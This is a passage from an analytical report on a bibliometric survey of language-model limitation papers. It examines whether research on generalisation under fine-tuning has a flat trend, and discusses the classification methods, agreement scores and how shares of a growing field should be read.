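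The researchers kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 terms, such as "LLM", "LoRA" or "jailbreak". This left 55,475 arXiv papers and 8,635 ACL papers. Llama-3.1-70B then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 for how fully it discussed the limitations of language models. The 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher, 12,261 of them from arXiv, were counted as limitation papers.

The researchers checked the model's ratings against human ratings of 445 papers. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The model's agreement with people was 0.74, and people's agreement with one another was 0.75. That is reassuring, but a single master's student rated 195 of the papers, and only 108 papers had a human rating of 3 or more.

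Two methods then sorted the limitation papers by topic. The first, HDBSCAN with BERTopic, turns each paper's statements about limitations into a list of numbers, groups papers with similar lists, and gives each paper at most one topic. The second, LLooM, produced the flat trend. It uses one language model to propose topics and another to check each paper for each topic, so a paper can have several.

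### One topic, several trends

The trend depends on which papers the researchers counted and what they divided the count by. These are LLooM's results for generalisation.

| Papers | Divided by | Share about generalisation | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Papers on language models | 5.88%, 5.99%, 5.83% and 5.95% in 2022, 2023, 2024 and early 2025 | Flat |
| arXiv | Limitation papers | From about 35% in mid-2022 to 20% | Significant fall |
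| ACL | Papers on language models | 3.9%, 7.2% and 8.6% in 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Rise |
| ACL | Limitation papers | Between 10% and 35%, varying by quarter | No significant trend |

The two arXiv trends are compatible, because

share of language-model papers = share of limitation papers × limitation papers' share of language-model papers

Research on generalisation grew about as fast as language-model research as a whole, while research on other limitations grew faster. In 2022, generalisation papers made up 5.88% of arXiv's language-model papers and 35% of those on limitations, which implies that about 17% of the language-model papers were on limitations. By early 2025, the generalisation shares were 5.95% and 20%, which implies about 30%, matching the survey's own figure for the end of 2024. Papers on hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, rose from 1.28% to 4.40% of arXiv's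 language-model papers, and those on security risks rose from 1.04% to 3.68%.

The test for a significant trend compares every pair of quarters and counts how often the later one is higher and how often it is lower. It can detect a steady drift, but it ignores how large the changes are. Kostikova and colleagues applied it to 15 arXiv topics. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce 0.75 false positives on average if no topic had a trend.

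Much of the fall also seems to have happened early. Topic shares were volatile until early 2023, when most topics had fewer than 100 arXiv papers. After that, generalisation's share was flat or fell slightly before levelling off.

### A flat share in a growing field

A constant share of a growing total means a growing number of papers. Multiplying the arXiv shares by the number of papers that passed the keyword filter gives

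2022: 0.0588 × 5,726 ≈ 340 papers

2024: 0.0583 × 27,700 ≈ 1,600 papers

These counts are approximate and probably too high, because some papers that passed the filter weren't about language models. Kostikova and colleagues based their shares on 41,991 arXiv papers, about a quarter fewer than the 55,475 that passed. If the smaller total grew at the same rate, the counts would be about 255 for 2022 and 1,220 for 2024. Either way, there were nearly five times as many papers in 2024 as in 2022. The same calculation gives about 520 papers for the first three months of 2025, more than in all of 2022.

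As a share of all papers collected from arXiv, including those unrelated to language models, papers on generalisation roughly tripled, from about 0.6% in 2022 to 1.9% in 2024. The "flat" trend therefore describes only their share of language-model research.

Language-model research has kept growing since. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 944 papers with a language-model keyword at five venues in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. If a constant share of those papers had been about generalisation, the number about it would have nearly quadrupled in two years.

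Flat shares are also common. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) sorted papers on language processing into 70 topics and compared two periods. It classed 39 topics, holding 62% of the papers, as broadly balanced, meaning that neither period supplied more than 60% of a topic's papers after adjusting for the size of each period. A topic's share could therefore rise by half and still count as balanced. Since so many topics have a roughly flat share, we can infer little about generalisation from its having one.

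### What the generalisation label covers

LLooM assigned the arXiv label by checking whether a text discusses the inability of language models to generalise "across different tasks or inputs". This includes fine-tuned models that fail under distribution shift, but also prompted models that fail on a new kind of puzzle. Kostikova and colleagues quote, as one example, a paper concluding that models had learned "spurious heuristics" instead of natural language inference, the problem HANS exposed. Their example for the ACL topic, from the first sorting method, concerns models that parse specialised text without examples or fine-tuning.

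The combined share could therefore stay steady while its parts change. In an invented example, if papers on fine-tuning under shift fell from 3% to 1% of the total while papers on other failures to generalise rose from 3% to 5%, the combined share would stay at 6%.

LLooM's question for the ACL papers was worded differently. It covered generalising across domains and scenarios, and also limits on a model's ability to understand context. This may partly explain why the ACL share rose while the arXiv share stayed flat.

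LLooM found a generalisation topic in the arXiv papers, but the first method did not. One of the first method's 15 arXiv topics, "Context & Memory Limitations", had "finetune", "generalization" and "forget" among its typical words, along with "long" and "token". Both methods found a generalisation topic in the ACL papers, but only 15.5% of the papers that at least one method put in that topic were put there by both.

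The first method's ACL topic is probably closer to this report's subject, because its most typical word is "finetune" and the others include "domain", "distribution", "out-of-distribution" and "shift". The topic grew from 1.5% of ACL language-model papers in 2022 to 2.4% in 2023 and 2.9% in 2024, but showed no significant trend among limitation papers. If this narrower topic is the better measure, attention to the problem was still growing in 2024, but more slowly than in 2023.

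Two researchers also sorted 60 arXiv papers into LLooM's topics by hand. Their agreement, adjusted for chance and with 1 as perfect, was 0.53 with each other and about 0.5 with LLooM. For 50 ACL papers, the figures were 0.70 and 0.61. On arXiv papers, LLooM agreed with each researcher nearly as well as the researchers agreed with each other, but the two researchers often disagreed about a paper's topic. These scores average over all topics, and a sample this small can contain only a few papers on generalisation, so they don't show how accurate the generalisation label is.

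Kostikova and colleagues' overall figure for generalisation on arXiv, 10.1% of limitation papers, also needs care, because 5.9% of 41,991 papers is about 2,480, or 20% of the 12,261 limitation papers. The 10.1% may be a share of all the labels that LLooM assigned, since many papers received several.

The count also excludes papers rated below 3. Llama gave 20,810 arXiv papers a rating of 2, which meant that the abstract mentioned a limitation only in passing, often to justify a new method. A paper that proposes a remedy for out-of-distribution failures could easily get that rating and be excluded. If researchers moved from demonstrating failures to fixing them, the count could fall even if the amount of work on the problem stayed the same.

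### Settled, stuck, renamed or in steady demand

The number of papers grew almost fivefold in two years, which is weak evidence that the problem is unsettled. Researchers might lose interest in a settled problem, but they may also keep testing for a failure after they know how to prevent it. More direct evidence is that researchers still disagree over SFT and RL, and that the same models rank differently on different test sets.

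The flat share is also consistent with researchers being stuck and reporting the same failures in newer models each year. But progress can produce papers too, because other researchers may test a successful remedy on more models and tasks. An abstract that describes the original failure at length would count towards the topic whether or not the remedy worked.

A third possibility is that the work continued under other names. LLooM has a separate topic for forgetting, which made up 0.62%, 0.54%, 0.76% and 0.59% of arXiv's language-model papers over the four periods. Together, forgetting and generalisation made up 6.50%, 6.53%, 6.59% and 6.54%, assuming that no paper had both labels. The combined share is just as flat, so a shift of papers from one label to the other cannot have hidden much change.

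The survey's data end in March 2025, too early to capture other new names. The papers that set off the SFT and RL debate and the work on emergent misalignment date mostly from that year. LLooM might also miss emergent misalignment because its question is about a failure to generalise, whereas models with emergent misalignment generalised a harmful rule too widely. It might count such papers under alignment instead. Alignment's share of arXiv's language-model papers rose from 1.87% to 5.23% over the survey period.

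Names matter even more in counts based on topic labels. *Paper Espresso* (2026) describes an automatic system that produced 6,673 different topic labels for 13,388 papers. Each paper has about three labels, so each label applies to six papers on average. If a count follows a single label over time, a topic could seem to disappear when only its name has changed.

Steady demand is the most likely of the four explanations, though the count alone is not enough to establish it. Researchers need to test generalisation separately for each new model, language and application, so the number of tests grows with the field.

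About half of the arXiv papers on generalisation (1,186 of roughly 2,480) also have the reasoning label. A paper that tests a reasoning model on unfamiliar puzzles counts towards both topics, whatever the reason for the test. Kostikova and colleagues suggest that such overlaps help keep the trends stable, because a topic continues to be counted through its links to others.

A falling share would be no easier to interpret. The share of arXiv limitation papers about bias and fairness also fell significantly, but few people would conclude that language models had stopped being biased. Meanwhile, the topic's share of language-model papers rose slightly, from 3.73% to 4.12%.

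### Long context as a warning

A count of papers can easily mislead. Someone who saw only the figures for long context, meaning a model's ability to use very long inputs, might think the problem was being solved. On arXiv, the share of limitation papers that the first sorting method placed under "Context & Memory Limitations" fell significantly, from 25% in early 2022 to 12–13% by 2025. Kostikova and colleagues suggest that models had become better at handling long inputs, partly through retrieval.

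In the ACL papers, LLooM's long-context topic rose from about 2% of limitation papers in the second quarter of 2022 to a peak of 10% in the third quarter of 2024. The trend was only just significant (p = 0.0491). On arXiv, the topic's share of limitation papers showed no trend, but its share of language-model papers rose from 0.69% to 1.63%.

These figures partly measure different things, since the arXiv topic that declined also covered forgetting and fine-tuning. But that makes the warning more relevant to generalisation, because its typical words were grouped into the same topic. Someone could cite the topic's decline to argue that fine-tuning under shift was fading as a concern, or cite LLooM's flat share to argue that it wasn't.

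Interest in a subject can also grow because models are improving at it. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) analysed more than 100,000 conference papers and found that the number of papers on long-context modelling had passed 200 a year by 2025. That count covers long-context work in general, including papers that extend what models can do as well as papers about where they fail.

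Kostikova and colleagues themselves warn that their trends reflect how often researchers discuss a limitation, and that they don't measure how severe it is.

### What would show that the problem is settled

The journal version of the survey (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appeared in April 2026, but its data still end in March 2025. The flat share therefore describes a period that ended before most of the SFT and RL experiments discussed earlier. The newer counts described above track the growth of language-model research or of other topics within it. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues have released their data and method and propose adding new papers regularly, so others could extend the trend.

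Even an up-to-date count wouldn't show whether the problem is settled, because "settled" can mean either solved or understood. The problem is solved when the failures stop, and understood when researchers agree on the causes and can predict the failures, even if they can't prevent them all.

To show that the problem is solved, researchers could fine-tune each new generation of base models on the same narrow datasets and test them on newly collected texts from several other sources. The problem would be solved for those tasks if the models consistently did almost as well as models trained on those texts across many kinds of shift, including tests built to expose likely shortcuts, and if negative transfer became rare.

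Researchers would have evidence that they understand the problem if they could predict, before testing, which fine-tuned models will fail on which data and by how much. Other groups would then check the predictions on models and tasks not used to make them.

A survey of papers could help show whether the problem is settled if it recorded findings as well as topics. Researchers could draw a random sample from each year and note the base model, how the test data differed from the training data, how much performance dropped and whether any remedy worked. If the drop shrank steadily on comparable tests, that would be much better evidence than a decline in the number of papers. The survey would still have to account for publication bias, because surprising failures are easier to publish than routine successes. Including the routine tests that developers report when they release a model would reduce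 that bias.
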